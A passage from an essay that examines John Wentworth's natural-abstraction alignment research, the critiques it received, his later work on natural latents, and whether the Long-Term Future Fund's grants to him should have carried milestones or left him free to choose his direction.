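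Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation, but Soares's first few attempts to explain the problem in general terms failed. The mistake became clear only when Soares reduced a sweeping claim about markets to two people and two offers. A part-time grantmaker with dozens of applications could not work through every important claim this way. Soares did not manage it for natural abstraction, even after months of intermittent effort. He mainly objected that a central theorem applied only to infinitely many variables, though he thought someone could probably repair the theorem and wanted to see the result.

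### Wentworth's replies

Wentworth conceded that he had claimed too much for the Telephone Theorem. One of the three reviewers later recalled that he and Wentworth hardly seemed to disagree in a brief exchange in the comments. But the reviewer still found Wentworth's writing about the agenda "wildly more optimistic" than his own view, and regretted that the review had not made this clearer.

Wentworth agreed with Jenner and colleagues that the theory had to work at finite distances, not only in infinite systems. The fullest answer to them and to Soares was natural latents, the main focus of his work in 2023 and 2024. The natural latents theorems apply to as few as two observables and include explicit error bounds. Wentworth later said that handling approximation had been the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics and that natural latents had basically solved it. Soares's objection to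 the earlier theorem was therefore fair when he published it, but it does not apply to the later theory.

They also met much of the demand for precision. Wentworth and Lorell released their formal paper as a preprint in 2025, almost six years after the first grant. It does not appear to have been peer reviewed by a journal or conference.

His first answer to the objection about dividing a system into variables had not convinced Jenner and colleagues. In the 2023 version of the plan, he put the general point more strongly. He argued that the system, not the researcher, determines the right units, and that finding them requires studying the system. This explains what he wants from a theory of abstraction but gives no method for finding the units.

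He used the same argument against the reviewers' view that tracing how a network transforms its inputs was a good way to test what a neuron or direction in it means. He thought researchers treated these as the network's natural units mainly because they are simple to measure. Later evidence partly supports both sides. Separately trained sparse autoencoders disagree about most features, which suggests that the choice of units is a serious problem. But researchers who went ahead without a finished theory produced nearly all the useful evidence on convergence.

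In response to the request for experiments, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 on an image editor that would change natural latents inside an image-generating network, so that users could make natural edits such as moving one person's head. They tried the easiest option at every stage, hoping for either quick success or an informative failure. The editor did not work very well, and they learned little from it. Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". They also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid flow, without any notable result.

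By the end of 2025 Wentworth was defending the theoretical approach in more general terms. He argued that engineering usually works best where people understand the foundations, because theory narrows down what to try. He also thought he could get feedback by checking the mathematics against ordinary physical systems. That would test whether the definitions fit the world, but not whether networks learn the same abstractions.

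His work moved closer to established mathematics as he came to rely on singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a model's possible settings affects what it learns. But a commenter on the 2025 update objected that the theory's standard version describes a learner that considers every possible setting, while actual training explores only settings close to the current one.

The reviewers turned out to be largely right about delegation. At the end of 2022, Wentworth thought there was a 40% chance that alignment researchers would converge within one to two years on decoding the internal language of networks. Two years later, he and Lorell were planning on having to do more of the work themselves.

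### Whether the reviews affected his funding

The LTFF awarded the $180,000 grant in September 2022, six months before the reviews appeared, so they cannot have influenced it. The deadline for the algorithms had already passed by then, but Wentworth did not publicly report missing it until about three months later. He may have told the fund's managers privately.

Soares had already formed some of his doubts. He studied the work in 2022 and left his draft unfinished for about a year. A manager who asked him for a reference that summer might have heard a much less favourable opinion than MIRI researchers had given in 2021. A weakness of relying on references is that the answer can depend on which colleague the manager asks.

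Standards were also changing. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) reported in *December 2021* that the fund had accepted 54% of the applications it did not reject at the outset. Wentworth's third grant came from that round. By the time his one-year stipend would have run out, around September 2023, the fund was rejecting about four in five applications.

The unconfirmed $200,000 grant from 2023 may have been his first after the reviews. If the fund did make it, the criticism did not end his support or reduce it below the previous level. The managers could still have taken the criticism seriously. They might have agreed with most of it and still thought him more promising than other applicants, or they might have given more weight to his training of new researchers. He might also have asked for more than he received.

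If the listing is wrong, he may not have received LTFF money that year. Even then, the reviews would be only one possible explanation, since the fund was short of money and he might not have applied.

The 2025 grant is even harder to interpret. Soares, who wrote the harshest review, was a Recommender on SFF's main track, which supported Wentworth. He may have come to think better of the work after natural latents, or he may have given it nothing while his colleagues supported it, as the S-process allows. Without the individual allocations, outsiders can't tell how much, if anything, he allocated to it.

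The reviews may still have had some effect, such as encouraging Wentworth to put natural latents into a formal paper or leading managers to ask him harder questions. But the later grants have at most one-line public descriptions, and outsiders would have learned much more from a short explanation of each renewal than they can from the amounts.

### The LTFF's warnings about working alone

Daniel Eth's warnings of 2021 concerned drift, weak feedback and good work going unnoticed, and his remedy was to post more unfinished work.

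Adam Gleave assessed Adam Shimi in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report. Shimi had research experience from a PhD, weekly mentoring from Hubinger and a wish to join an organisation eventually, all of which could reassure a cautious manager. Gleave's main concern was that Shimi's earlier work in another field had attracted little attention, with six citations.

Wentworth was unusual in how many people read him. The same report credits him with influencing top AI safety researchers and producing a huge amount of high-quality work. By 2023 his popularity had created a different problem. One of the reviewers later explained that many newcomers had been excited about natural abstractions, and that some had overestimated the progress so far. A popular researcher's exaggerated claims can do more harm than an obscure one's because they can draw other people into a project for the wrong reasons.

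The agenda had attracted a lot of attention, but few people took up the formal proofs, software and experiments that Wentworth hoped others would help with. An online directory of alignment research estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on it full-time. The reviewer who wrote the retrospective also thought people discussed natural abstractions much less than they had in 2023.

Eth's remedy therefore made the work visible but was less effective at getting it checked. Wentworth was already posting unfinished ideas, and he got many comments, but the first detailed review came more than three years after the work began. He found a regular collaborator in Lorell and estimated that working together made him about three times as productive. A collaborator can catch many mistakes, but Lorell, like Wentworth, depends on the theory's success for funding and reputation, so he can't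 replace an outside critic.

The evidence on drift is mixed. Convergence between networks became a busy academic subject, so part of the field moved towards Wentworth's question. But he criticised the field for concentrating on language models. He preferred image models because a picture relates more directly to the physical world than text does, and he worried that findings about current language models would become less relevant as systems changed. One interpretability researcher objected that for most current questions, such as why networks divide into modules, it hardly matters whether the data are images or text.

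### Freedom or milestones

The best argument for giving an experienced researcher freedom is that nobody knows in advance which milestones are right. In April 2021 a sensible funder might have paid Wentworth to extend his tool using local linear approximations. That method failed almost immediately for chaotic systems. If his next payment had depended on completing that work, he might have spent months improving software that could not handle the most important cases. Natural latents, which he considers his strongest result, were not among the deliverables he promised in 2021.

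Gleave used similar reasoning when he supported unrestricted money for David Krueger's lab. He accepted that Krueger might spend it in disappointing ways, but Krueger had good reason to choose students carefully, and it was not clear that the fund could judge them better. Wentworth likewise knew more than the managers about which theorem to try next, which is also the strongest argument for Hubinger's "sort of tenure".

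The best argument for milestones is that the researchers kept postponing the main result they had promised. In 2021 the LTFF paid for tools to test the hypothesis, and the researchers still don't appear to have published a direct test. Each delay was reasonable on its own, and Wentworth usually explained the delays honestly. But a funder who considers each year separately can accept a sensible explanation every time without asking whether the original aim is still realistic.

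A missed milestone could require the researcher and the funder to discuss whether the project has changed and what evidence would make them stop, without automatically ending the funding. Vague aims make this discussion harder because it is difficult to tell what would count against them, much as it is with a vague theorem.

This record favors leaving the research direction free and attaching conditions to reporting and checking. Wentworth estimated in 2022 that running a computational experiment and exploring its results takes a few days, or perhaps a couple of weeks. Asking him for a short public account of each experiment, including the failures, would have let other researchers see what he had tried in the Game of Life and why it failed, without tying him to a particular theory.

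The fund could also have paid someone to check the main proofs before each renewal. As a rough guide, Gleave wrote in 2021 that he would weakly favour paying $100 for an extra hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time. At that price, 100 hours would cost $10,000, less than 6% of the 2022 grant. A junior researcher might miss subtle errors, and a suitable expert could cost more. But even a partial check of the proof Wentworth announced in December 2022 might have exposed the problem before he planned his next algorithms around it.
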